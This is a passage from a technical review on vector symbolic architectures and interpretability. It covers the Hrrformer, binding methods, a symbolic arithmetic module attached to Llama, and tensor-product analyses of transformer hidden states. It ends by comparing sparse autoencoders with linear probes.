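The computation in the Hrrformer's attention step grows in proportion to the sequence length T instead of T². Standard attention gives each token a blend of other tokens' values, but in the Hrrformer's attention step, other tokens affect only the weight applied to each token's own value.

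Alam and colleagues describe the softmax as a clean-up step. When they used the estimates directly, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. But the softmax compares the estimates with other, unlabeled vectors from the same sequence, so it does not return a symbol that a person could read.

On Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 items, a multi-layer Hrrformer averaged 60.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a standard transformer and 62.0% for the best model, Luna-256. The Hrrformer trained for 20 passes through the data, while the others took 200. Like all the models compared, it failed on the longest task. In a speed test, the multi-layer version processed examples 10 times as fast as Luna-256 and used 71% less memory. A single-layer version was 28 times as fast and averaged 60.0% accuracy.

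The Hrrformer's main application was detecting malware from a program's raw bytes. It reached its best accuracy, 91.0%, with sequences of 16,384 bytes. The standard transformer ran out of memory at half that length, and Luna-256 exceeded the time limit. The Hrrformer could process up to 131,072 bytes.

These results cannot come from reading individual items out of the memory. Each of the network's eight attention units, called heads, stored the sum of 16,384 pairs in one vector of 32 entries. If the vectors were random, the right value would stand out from a wrong one by only about 0.03 standard deviations. This figure is only a guide, because trained vectors are not random and the same bytes recur many times. Still, the network must be using some coarser property of the whole sequence.

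For image tasks, Alam and colleagues arranged the trained model's attention weights in a square and could make out the shapes of airplanes, dogs and horses. The pictures show which pixels received more weight, but not what any vector represents.

### Cheaper binding and binding that respects order

Alam, Oberle and colleagues note in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2024) that most vector symbolic methods predate modern deep learning. Their alternative binds two vectors by multiplying matching entries and unbinds by dividing them. To keep the division stable, they draw half the entries from around a positive number and half from around its negative, so few are near zero. They derive the method from Hadamard matrices, tables of +1s and −1s used in place of the Fourier transform, but the matrices cancel out of the final formula. Binding vectors with D entries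 therefore takes D steps, compared with about D log D for circular convolution.

In Ganesan and colleagues' labelling task, the Hadamard-based method scored higher than circular convolution on all eight datasets. On the four smaller datasets, its ranking quality was 0.6 to 4.2 points higher.

The other application uses binding to make data unreadable. A user binds an image to a secret random vector and sends the bound vector to an outside company, which runs most of the network. The user then unbinds the output with the same secret and finishes the computation locally. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 48.8% with circular convolution. Clustering algorithms could not group intercepted vectors by class, except on images of handwritten digits. Alam and colleagues say the protection is not guaranteed.

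Another weakness of most binding methods is that they ignore order. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (Yeung, Zou and colleagues, 2024) replaces each phase in a phase vector with a small matrix of complex numbers and binds by matrix multiplication, so A × B generally differs from B × A. With one-by-one matrices, the method reduces to ordinary phase vectors. Larger matrices keep more of the outer product, so the method lies between fixed-length binding and Smolensky's tensor products.

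In a nested record, this difference lets a reader distinguish the value stored under "key 1, then key 2" from the value under "key 2, then key 1". Yeung and colleagues confirmed this by decoding records they had built by hand.

They also showed that their binding can take the same mathematical form as attention, then replaced attention with it in a transformer trained to predict the next word. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

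| Text | Standard transformer | Transformer with matrix binding |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 29.2 | 27.5 to 27.6 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 94.8 | 91.5 to 94.0 |

The ranges cover eight ways of encoding word positions. The two kinds of model had about the same number of weights, and each score is an average of five training runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But it is small, about 0.08 bits per word on WikiText-2.

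Yeung and colleagues list transparency as a property their method preserves, but their evidence for the trained language model is its perplexity, and they report no symbols decoded from it. They trained the matrices that produce the model's queries, keys and values, and they suggest relaxing the constraint that keeps the codebook vectors well behaved to make the model more flexible. The clean decoding of their hand-built records therefore does not carry over to the language model.

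### A readable calculator inside Llama

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, kept an existing language model and attached a vector symbolic module to it. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights in 32 layers. For the question "What is 842 mod 910?", the system works as follows:

1. At layer 17, an encoder consisting of a single trained matrix converts the last token's hidden state into the record first × (hundreds × 8 + tens × 4 + ones × 2) + second × (hundreds × 9 + tens × 1 + ones × 0) + type × modulo.
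2. The system unbinds "type" and compares the result with eight known problem types. If no match scores at least 0.8, it leaves the language model alone.
3. Otherwise, it unbinds the digits and passes them to an ordinary Python function, which calculates the answer.
4. A second matrix, the decoder, converts the answer's vector into a hidden state. The system averages this with the original hidden state, and Llama continues from there.

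The researchers trained the encoder on problems whose correct records they knew. They trained the decoder first to reproduce hidden states and then to make Llama give the right answer. The table compares the system with Llama alone, Llama told to reason step by step, and Llama with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

| Problem (numbers up to three digits) | With the module | Llama alone | Step by step | LoRA |
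|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.0% | 57.0% | 74.0% | 18.3% |
| Multiplication (last three digits) | 97.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.4% | 62.8% | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| Least common multiple (last three digits) | 88.2% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| Square, then modulo | 65.3% | 3.0% | 22.0% | 3.0% |
| Bitwise AND | 92.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 20.3% |
| Bitwise XOR | 97.3% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
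| Bitwise OR | 86.9% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Addition (not trained) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 1.0% |
| Integer division (not trained) | 98.1% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 51.0% |

On the eight trained types, the system averaged 90%, compared with 28% for step-by-step reasoning and 18% each for the other two. Dhanraj and Eliasmith write in their summary that the system solved "24.50 times more problems", a figure that appears to be the average of the ratios for individual tasks. It is so high because some baselines scored close to zero. On bitwise XOR, for example, the system scored 97.3%, which is 97 times the step-by-step score.

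The baselines are also weak. LoRA training lowered Llama's score on modulo, one of the tasks it trained on, from 57.0% to 18.3%, which suggests that the fine-tuning went badly. A fairer baseline would have been Llama able to call the same Python functions, since those functions do all the arithmetic in the new system. The vector passes them two numbers and a problem type. A probe that predicted each digit separately might have done this equally well, but the researchers did not test one.

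The module reads digits accurately at layer 17, with error rates of 1.5% for the hundreds digit, 2.0% for the tens and 1.0% for the ones. The labels are well supported because the correct digits were known, and the module's own calculation certainly depends on them. The experiment does not show whether Llama uses the same digits in the same form when it calculates without the module.

The module's influence on Llama is less reliable. Llama failed many "square, then modulo" problems, and misread digits are unlikely to be the cause, because the module reads numbers the same way for every task. In many of these failures, the readable vector probably contained the right answer. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that such tasks may need several decoders at different layers.

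The module is meant to do nothing on problem types it wasn't trained on. For one integer division question, the closest known type was modulo, with a score of 0.57. This was below the 0.8 threshold, so the system did not intervene. A modulo question scored 1.03. The system's scores on the two untrained types stayed within a percentage point of Llama's own. But the researchers chose the threshold after looking at scores for these same types, and both are arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence for their claim that the module does not hinder the model on other tasks. To extend the calculator to a new kind of problem, someone has to write another function, and the decoder may need more training.

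### Programs that compile into networks

*Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026) presents a programming language whose compiler turns source code into a graph of vector and matrix operations that gradient descent can train. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* also expresses a programming language in vector symbolic form, but Sutra takes its symbols from existing embedding models, networks that turn words or other inputs into vectors.

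These vectors crowd into a narrow cone rather than pointing in random directions, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. Multiplying them entry by entry causes severe crosstalk, much as the correlated laser patterns did. Sutra instead gives each role a random rotation matrix and binds a filler to a role by rotating the filler with that role's matrix. Leonhart tested how often each method returned the right item from a codebook of 84.

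| Embedding model | Rotation, 8 pairs | Multiplication, 8 pairs | Rotation, 48 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text (768 entries) | 100% | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| all-minilm (384) | 100% | 7.5% | 42.3% |
| mxbai-embed-large (1,024) | 100% | 2.5% | 72.1% |
| ESM-2, for proteins (320) | 100% | 28.7% | 44.2% |

Rotation handles nesting poorly. With four pairs in each sum, decoding stayed perfect through two rounds of binding and unbinding but fell to chance by the eighth.

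Sutra's source code is readable, but its familiar words do not always have their usual meanings. The compiler turns "if c then a, else b" into

result = (1 + c)/2 · a + (1 − c)/2 · b

where c is +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown. At exactly +1 or −1, this selects one branch. At any value in between, the program returns a mixture of both. The formula for "and" is likewise exact only at −1, 0 and +1. If one input is 0.5 and the other is 0, the result is 0.125, so the combined statement counts as truer than one of its parts.

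Leonhart trained a program to sort 50 words into five classes. Its accuracy on those words rose from 18.7%, about chance, to 100%. She did not test it on new words, because she aimed only to show that gradients reach every adjustable part of the program.

A second program, with three classes, multiplied every similarity score by an adjustable number, which training raised from 1 to about 1.43. Leonhart then wrote the new value into the source code, recompiled it and got practically identical outputs. She describes the trained model as "legible, recompilable code".

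Her control experiment weakens that description. The program also learned one prototype vector for each class. Training the prototypes alone, with the multiplier fixed at 1, still gave 100% accuracy, while training the multiplier alone left accuracy at chance, so the readable number made no difference to accuracy. The program stores what it learned about the classes in three vectors of 768 numbers each, and reading the source code does not reveal what those numbers mean.

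### The gap in scale

Of these systems, Yeung and colleagues' transformer comes closest to a vector symbolic language model, though it keeps the rest of the transformer design. The experiment is small, as WikiText-2 contains only about two million words. Perplexity on such texts cannot be compared directly with the results developers report for current language models, but the ARC scores show how large the difference in ability is. The Llama hybrid relies on an ordinary transformer to interpret questions in English.

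Fixed codebooks are one possible reason for the gap, since a network that cannot change its symbols might learn less. Ganesan and colleagues found evidence against this for up to 31,000 labels, where fixed vectors did as well as trained ones, but they did not report the same comparison for 670,000 labels, where their method fell behind. A fixed set of roles is probably a greater handicap than fixed vectors. Dhanraj and Eliasmith could specify the record for an arithmetic question in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the roles and fillers needed for general text.

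Hardware is a weaker explanation. Standard graphics processors handle the large matrix multiplications in transformers very well, while Yeung and colleagues' binding takes more steps than binding phase vectors of the same total size. *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration for Scaling Matrix-Based Brain-Inspired Representations* (2026) proposes a special accelerator for their method. But the Hrrformer was faster than most of its rivals on ordinary graphics processors and used less memory than any of them. Better chips could make vector symbolic networks more efficient, but the Hrrformer did not become a general language model even though it was already fast.

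A lack of investment is harder to rule out. In 2021, Ganesan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had successfully trained a network by gradient descent using fixed-length binding. Experiments since then have been modest, and those on the Hadamard-based method each ran on a single graphics processor. As late as November 2026, the accelerator paper described published tests of Yeung and colleagues' method as small-scale. *Attention as Binding* cites earlier networks of this kind as proof that binding is compatible with both gradient-based learning and "scalable models". The results in this section support compatibility with gradient-based learning, but they don't show whether a 5% improvement in perplexity would persist in a model thousands of times larger.

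The capacity limit is an obstacle for any design that keeps a whole text in one fixed-length vector, because a language model often needs an exact name or number from much earlier in the text. Yeung and colleagues avoid this problem by making their matrices as large as the number of tokens, so the memory grows with the text. The limit therefore applies to binding only when the memory has a fixed length.

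The Llama module's contents are readable because its designers chose every role, filler and rule, and it can do only the eight kinds of calculation they provided. The Hrrformer and Yeung and colleagues' transformer learn their vectors from data, so they can work on malware, images and text without hand-chosen roles, fillers and rules, but training does not label what they learn. To be readable, a large model built from the same operations would need to keep its vectors tied to a codebook during training, and lowering perplexity alone would not ensure this.

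## Role and filler structure found inside transformers

Yeung and colleagues had to build binding into their transformer, but other researchers argue that ordinary transformers learn something close to it on their own. If so, a person could read and edit parts of a standard language model's hidden states much as in a VSA, even though nobody gave the model a codebook.

### GPT-2 as sums and matrix bindings

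Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector that reaches the last layer is a running sum. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) interprets this sum as superposition, multiplication by a matrix as binding, and multiplication by the matrix's inverse as unbinding.

On this reading, an attention head unbinds one part of each token's vector, adds up the parts from the relevant tokens, and binds the total with another matrix. Neurons in the next block then test which concepts are present. A neuron's weights are the sum of several concept vectors, and its threshold determines whether it activates when any one of those concepts is present ("or") or only when several are ("and").

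The vectors should then be nearly at right angles to each other, and a neuron's weights should look like a sum of known vectors. Knittel and colleagues checked both predictions in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The first held for its word vectors, attention matrices and output matrices. This is weak evidence that training produced the pattern, because the columns of a large random matrix are also nearly at right angles.

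For the second check, the researchers tried to rebuild each neuron's input weights by adding up word vectors and, in some cases, outputs of attention heads. In the first layer, the sums had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real weights for more than 80% of neurons. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include outputs of earlier neurons, the similarity was at least 0.3 for 30% to 50% of neurons.

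A search over so many words can find a match by chance. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 word vectors of 768 entries each. If they were all random, the sum of the 40 closest to a random target would have a cosine of about 0.6 with that target. Knittel and colleagues filtered their candidates, which should lower the cosine expected by chance, but the cosines alone are still weak evidence that a match is not due to chance.

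It is more convincing that the chosen words belong together. One neuron's list was mostly first names, such as Chris, Kevin and Jeff. The researchers also traced a chain of neurons that seemed to promote the word "to". When they switched one of these neurons off, the model's score for "to" fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

### Attention as unbinding

*Attention as Binding* treats keys as roles, values as fillers, and a token's query as the role to look up. The parallel is exact for a simplified kind of attention that weights each value vᵢ by the dot product of its key kᵢ with the query q:

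output = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a tensor product representation, and multiplying it by q unbinds the filler.

Standard attention differs because its softmax exaggerates the gaps between dot products, which suppresses crosstalk by an amount that depends on how far the top score leads. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a token that scores 4 points above all the others gets only 5% of the weight, while one that scores 10 points above them gets 96%.

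The paper predicts that attention will most resemble unbinding when keys are nearly orthogonal and attention weight is concentrated on a few tokens. It reports no experiments but proposes several. One would insert known role–filler pairs into a model's hidden states and test whether a probe can recover each filler from its role. Adding more pairs, or more similar ones, should produce a capacity curve like those for hypervectors. The paper also predicts that models will confuse variables whose roles overlap.

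Any memory whose items interfere with each other would show some of these effects. But if a transformer uses binding, its hidden states should also have separable parts that keep their form in new combinations. The experiments below test this directly.

### Hidden states as tensor products

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write a tensor product for each input and train it to imitate the network's hidden state h:

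h ≈ W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here ⊗ is the outer product. Training adjusts the vectors for the fillers f and roles r, the constant vector b, and the matrix W, which turns the table of products into a vector of the right length. The network itself stays frozen. The formula, called a tensor product encoder, receives only the symbols and their positions.

Zhang and McCoy began with small recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Such networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single vector as memory. On average, the encoders accounted for 94% of the variation in the hidden states (an R² of 0.94). When they replaced the real hidden states with the encoders' approximations, the networks still produced the whole correct output 99.97% of the time, so the unexplained 6% hardly affected behaviour.

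Zhang and McCoy then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was above 0.90 for each of the three embedding models. For the three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, they imitated the hidden state at the full stop, which comes after the whole sentence. R² was above 0.60 for these models, so up to 40% of the variation could be unexplained. They suggest that the fit is lower because these vectors were not trained to summarise sentences.

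A good fit alone does not establish binding. The sentence frame never changes, so a lookup table with 159 vectors, one for each word in each slot, would fit at least as well. A tensor product differs from a lookup table by using the same filler vector for "chef" as subject and as object, but the encoder can still store separate subject and object versions in different parts of one long filler vector. Testing the encoder on combinations missing from its training can rule this out. Zhang and McCoy report success in an exploratory test of this kind.

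### How a probe becomes unbinding

If a hidden state follows the formula above, a reader can work backwards to find the filler of role j:

scores = F · W⁺(h − b) · uⱼ

Subtracting b and applying W⁺, an approximate inverse of W, recovers the table of products. The vector uⱼ has a dot product of 1 with role j and 0 with the other roles, so multiplying by it leaves only that role's filler. Comparing the result with F, the list of known filler vectors, gives each candidate a score. Every step is linear, so the whole calculation reduces to one matrix and one constant, which is the form of a linear probe. It is also the usual VSA readout of unbinding followed by a comparison with the codebook.

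Zhang and McCoy built probes from this formula without training them separately. These probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones, and in some recurrent networks both kinds did badly at the same positions. The encoders for those networks had passed the substitution test, so the hidden states did contain the numbers that the probes failed to recover, but in a form that linear probes could not fully separate. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present.

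The encoders also reproduced the effects of activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another to see what changes. In one pair of prompts, a linguist or an actor sees a student, and the model must complete "the student will be seen by the". Copying the right activity makes the model give the other prompt's answer. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change from the difference between the two fillers in the subject role. Across all layers and positions in three language models, the effects of this calculated change correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching. This is causal evidence for a vector that represents "linguist as subject", although a lookup table could supply the same vector.

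### Replacing a language model's hidden states

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of encoder on a larger scale. Their method, DISCOVER, replaces a network's hidden states with the formula's output and checks whether the network still gives the right answers.

The researchers first trained four kinds of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The researchers had to choose the roles themselves, so they compared five schemes. The best described each letter by its distance from both ends of the list. With these roles, the networks gave the right answer at least 97.3% of the time on average in each of the twelve combinations of network and task.

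One of the other schemes gave every letter the same role. It failed on all three tasks but worked when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Another scheme defined a letter's role by its two neighbours. It had 729 roles, compared with 21 for the best scheme, but still did worse, so the formula doesn't succeed just because it has many adjustable parameters.

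McCoy and colleagues again studied the hidden state at the full stop, this time in seven language models. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding sentence from that state. Using the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network reconstructed 71% of varied sentences word for word. It reconstructed 96% when given DISCOVER's imitation of the hidden state instead.

McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has a symbolic structure but implements it imperfectly. It also means that inspecting the imitation can mislead, because DISCOVER builds it from the correct sentence and can therefore include words that the real hidden state has lost or blurred. Someone who read the imitation would then overestimate what the model had retained. The researchers acknowledge that a successful imitation does not show that the network holds everything the imitation contains.

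The main experiment avoids the extra network and uses GPT-OSS-20B's own answers. It covers six tasks:

- calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- making a sentence passive
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
- turning a statement into a question

The researchers replaced the hidden states for the variable part of each prompt, at every layer, and left those for the fixed instructions unchanged. In the best scheme, they assumed that each token's vector describes that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. One role was "the subject noun, as represented at the object's adjective". With these replacements, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

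For these tasks, the formula meets the completeness test well because what it leaves out has little effect on the answers. But the prompts hold tone, topic and most other features constant, so the experiment cannot show whether the hidden states also contain something that would matter in a different conversation.

### Editing one part

A tensor product is a sum, so a researcher can change one fact by subtracting one term and adding another. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the edit is

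new state = old state − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

Earlier words leave traces in later tokens, so McCoy and colleagues applied such edits to every hidden state that should change according to their formula. The table shows how often GPT-OSS then answered as if the prompt itself had changed.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
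| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change an element of a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

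For instance, changing 3 to 8 inside the model's representation of −2 + 3 × −4 should change its answer from −14 to −34. Most of the edits in the table scored above the overall average, so some of the others must have scored noticeably lower.

Aydede left it as an empirical question whether a network can work directly on compressed structures. These edits are evidence that GPT-OSS does so on these tasks. They meet the causal test more directly than a probe can. The labels are also reliable, because the researchers wrote the prompts and knew each word's role in them.

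The edits also suggest that GPT-OSS spreads structure across many tokens. Changing a word's identity worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's own vectors, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well that way. In two of the language tasks, edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

### Combinations the encoder had not seen

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network uses binding or a lookup table by training new encoders with some pairs left out. For example, one encoder saw the letter C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network builds "C in third place" from reusable parts, the encoder should predict the missing vector correctly.

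An encoder without reusable parts could still place the familiar letters and guess the positions of the others. With n unfamiliar pairs, it would guess correctly once in n! attempts on average, or one in six for three pairs. DISCOVER did much better than this guessing rate for the full stops in all seven language models and on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks.

Arithmetic was the exception, even though edits to calculations had worked 97.8% of the time. A successful edit therefore does not by itself show that a model binds reusable parts. GPT-OSS may store something like "3 as second number" as a single item, or noise may have hidden the regularity. Either way, someone could change the number without knowing how the model would represent an unfamiliar combination.

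### A probe with its own codebook

The *Hyperdimensional Probe* works in the opposite direction, from a hidden state to symbols. Its inventors chose 2,996 concepts and gave each a random +1/−1 vector of 4,096 entries. For the analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", the target code is

sign(Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso)

A language model reads the analogy without its last word. The probe groups the hidden states from the second half of the model's layers into five clusters, sums the cluster averages, and passes the sum to a small neural network trained to produce the target code. A reader can then multiply that network's output by the code for Mexico and check whether the result resembles the code for peso.

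Codes produced after training on nearly 396,000 examples had an average cosine of 0.88 with their targets across six language models. The baseline is 0.5, not zero. With random concept vectors, the two products cancel to zero at about half the positions, and the program apparently turns these zeros into −1. About 75% of the target's entries are then −1, so a network that always outputs −1 gets a cosine of 0.5. The researchers also measured 0.5 after scrambling the hidden states.

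The main test used analogies reworded as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table shows how often each method found the missing word. The logit-based method converts intermediate hidden states directly into next-token predictions, skipping the remaining layers. In the sparse autoencoder columns, a success means that the word is linked to one of the 10 or 100 most active features.

| Model | Model's own next word | Logit-based method | Sparse autoencoder, top 10 | Sparse autoencoder, top 100 | Hyperdimensional Probe |
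|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7% | 30.0% | 6.3% | 40.2% | 69.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36.9% | 41.3% | 20.5% | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.9% | 58.5% | 74.9% | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 52.9% | 71.4% | 52.6% | 89.3% | 87.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1% | 77.3% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 54.2% | 45.7% | 82.1% | 83.2% |

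Llama 4 Scout's own score is low mainly because the model usually predicted a space first. The probe found the missing word together with its partner, such as peso with Mexico, in 76% of cases and found no concept in 12%. For mathematical analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it found no concept in about 90% of cases in the two models for which the researchers give a breakdown.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained with the correct concepts as targets, whereas the sparse autoencoders had no labels and the logit-based method involves no training. An ordinary supervised probe trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline. The researchers did not test one, saying it would require a fundamentally different approach.

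A more serious problem is that the test reused the pairs from training. The probe's network has at least 55 million weights and had already learned to produce "Mexico × peso" from the first version of the analogy. It may only need to detect Mexico and the topic of currencies in the hidden state, and supply peso from its own weights.

This would also explain why the probe often found the answer when the language model did not. In about half of the Llama 4 cases, the right word was not among the model's five most likely tokens, but the probe still found it with its partner in 70% of those cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had encoded the answer but failed to output it.

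Two control tests, one with scrambled hidden states and one with unrelated concepts, had success rates of 8% and 10%. They show that the probe needs information from the real hidden state, but they do not show that this information includes peso. A better test would leave some countries' currencies out of the training data, as McCoy and colleagues did with role–filler pairs.

The researchers also caution that the core method cannot establish causes, because it converts hidden states into codes but not the reverse. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a two-way version and used it to switch a model's output from one language to another. Success ranged from 20% to 96%, depending on the languages. This result is evidence that a language vector can influence the model, but the experiment did not test whether the model uses the decoded analogies.

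### Tags, pointers and symbol heads

A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so it could keep facts apart without binding them inside one vector. Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024) proposes binding identifiers, which work like matching tags. For "Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo", the simplest version gives the four names these vectors:

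- Anna + tag 1
- Rome + tag 1
- Ben + tag 2
- Oslo + tag 2

The model retrieves Ben's city by selecting the city with Ben's tag. Addition is enough because Anna and Ben never share a vector.

A tensor product encoder could imitate this scheme perfectly. If the filler and role vectors each have an extra entry of 1, their outer product includes both original vectors, and W can pick them out and add them. A good fit to a hidden state with only one role–filler pair therefore cannot distinguish multiplication from tags. If one vector has to hold both people, however, tags fail because

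Anna + tag 1 + Ben + tag 2 = Anna + tag 2 + Ben + tag 1

The results for full stops, where one vector holds a whole sentence, suggest that simple tags are not a complete explanation. So does the finding that the formula fitted GPT-OSS's hidden states best when it put several role-filler pairs in each one. But a word's identity was mostly local to its own token, as we would expect if models used tags. A model could use tags between tokens and multiplicative binding within them.

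Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's *Mixing Mechanisms* (2026) proposes that models combine several ways of finding the right item. If a text pairs Ben with Oslo, the second city it mentions, a model might find Oslo by its position in the text, by its pairing with Ben, or by following a pointer straight to it. A pointer gives the location of a value but doesn't contain the value itself, so someone who decoded only the vector with the pointer would miss the answer.

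In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang et al. identify three kinds of attention head that perform successive steps of a computation. Suppose a prompt contains patterns such as "cat, pen, cat", and the model must complete "cup, key". Symbol abstraction heads in early layers replace the words with variables based on how they relate to each other, giving A, B, A. Symbolic induction heads then predict that the next variable is A, and retrieval heads in later layers fetch its value, "cup".

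This is compatible with tensor products, since McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of hidden states but leave open how the network produces it, including whether it ever calculates an outer product. Their method also cannot identify the binding operation, because all the major vector symbolic methods are special cases of their formula. Circular convolution, for example, is an outer product followed by a particular choice of W. A successful fit supports the general pattern of multiplying roles with fillers and adding the results, but does not show which VSA the model resembles.

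### How much the researchers built in

McCoy and colleagues point out that a short symbolic program could perfectly solve every task in the DISCOVER experiments. A model that does such a task well must track which item fills which role, so it had to encode that information in some form. The discovery is that a simple formula can reproduce this encoding, and that the formula's parts can be edited and often recombined.

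The choice of roles is harder to dismiss as a limitation. For each task, the researchers wrote a parser that labels every token with roles such as "second letter in the list stored in x", so part of understanding the prompt happens in the parser. Unsuitable roles failed, which shows that the method can rule out a proposed scheme, but it can only test schemes that somebody has thought of. In earlier work on a simpler network, Soulos and colleagues let the encoder form its own roles. Nobody has done this for the GPT-OSS tasks, and ordinary conversation has no agreed list of roles to start from.

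The formula may also suggest that a network has abilities it lacks. VSA binding works on role-filler pairs that have never occurred together, but trained networks often fail on them. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject made mistakes when it was the object.

They suggest that a network may develop composable representations only for the combinations it met in training. Their tests with missing pairs cannot rule this out, because they withheld the pairs only from the encoder, not from the network. Someone who has decoded "hedgehog" and "object" separately therefore cannot assume the model will handle them together.

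## How well standard transformers can be inspected by other means

Most researchers first use tools to search a transformer for features and then try to work out what those features mean, whereas McCoy and colleagues wrote out the symbols and roles for each task in advance.

### Superposition without a codebook

A network can spread information over many neurons in two ways, which *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls composition and superposition. Suppose every object has one of four colours and one of four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

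| Code | Neurons needed | What is active for a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | The "red circle" neuron |
| Composition | 8 | The "red" neuron and the "circle" neuron |
| Superposition | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as on, off, on, on |

Composition helps a reader, because eight features explain all sixteen objects. With the arbitrary patterns, the reader has to learn each object separately.

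The two strategies compete for the same set of activity patterns. Ten on–off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, which can represent 1,024 features if exactly one is present at a time, but only ten if the features can occur in any combination. Networks can partly avoid this trade-off because most features are rarely present. If at most two of 1,000 features occur together, there are about 500,000 combinations, which 19 neurons could in principle tell apart.

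A VSA record also mixes the strategies, because it composes a separate direction for each coloured shape and then adds a few of these. A transformer's hidden state may be a similar sum, but a reader starts out knowing much less about it.

| | Vector symbolic sum | Hidden state of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Drawn at random in advance | Learned in training |
| Labels | Assigned by the designer | None until someone interprets them |
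| Similarity between directions | Near zero unless designed otherwise | Often high for related features |
| Number present at once | Set by the designer | Unknown, and different for each token |

The capacity formulas therefore give no error rate for reading a hidden state. They assume independent directions and a known codebook.

Olah also points out that probes can mislead. In the sixteen-neuron code, a probe would detect "red" perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects, although the code has no red feature. *Relational Composition* (2024) adds that a search for meaningful directions may miss the tags that link one item to another, since a tag need not correspond to anything in the text.

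### What a learned dictionary recovers

A sparse autoencoder tries to construct the missing codebook. It approximates each hidden state h as a sum of dictionary directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both the error in this approximation and the number or size of the nonzero strengths, so only a few features are active for any token.

The dictionary may divide concepts differently from how a person would. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature in the related kind of dictionary they used was active for all twelve, so the dictionary had no single symbol for "about to write *during*". Larger dictionaries split concepts even more finely. A specific feature can also replace a general one in some cases, so that the general feature represents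 something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

Labels based on example texts can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues initially took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". They found the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few topics allow. The feature detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.

Simple probes have often beaten sparse autoencoders at finding a known property. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw hidden states was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on those new requests, and the team made autoencoder research a lower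 priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including ones with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

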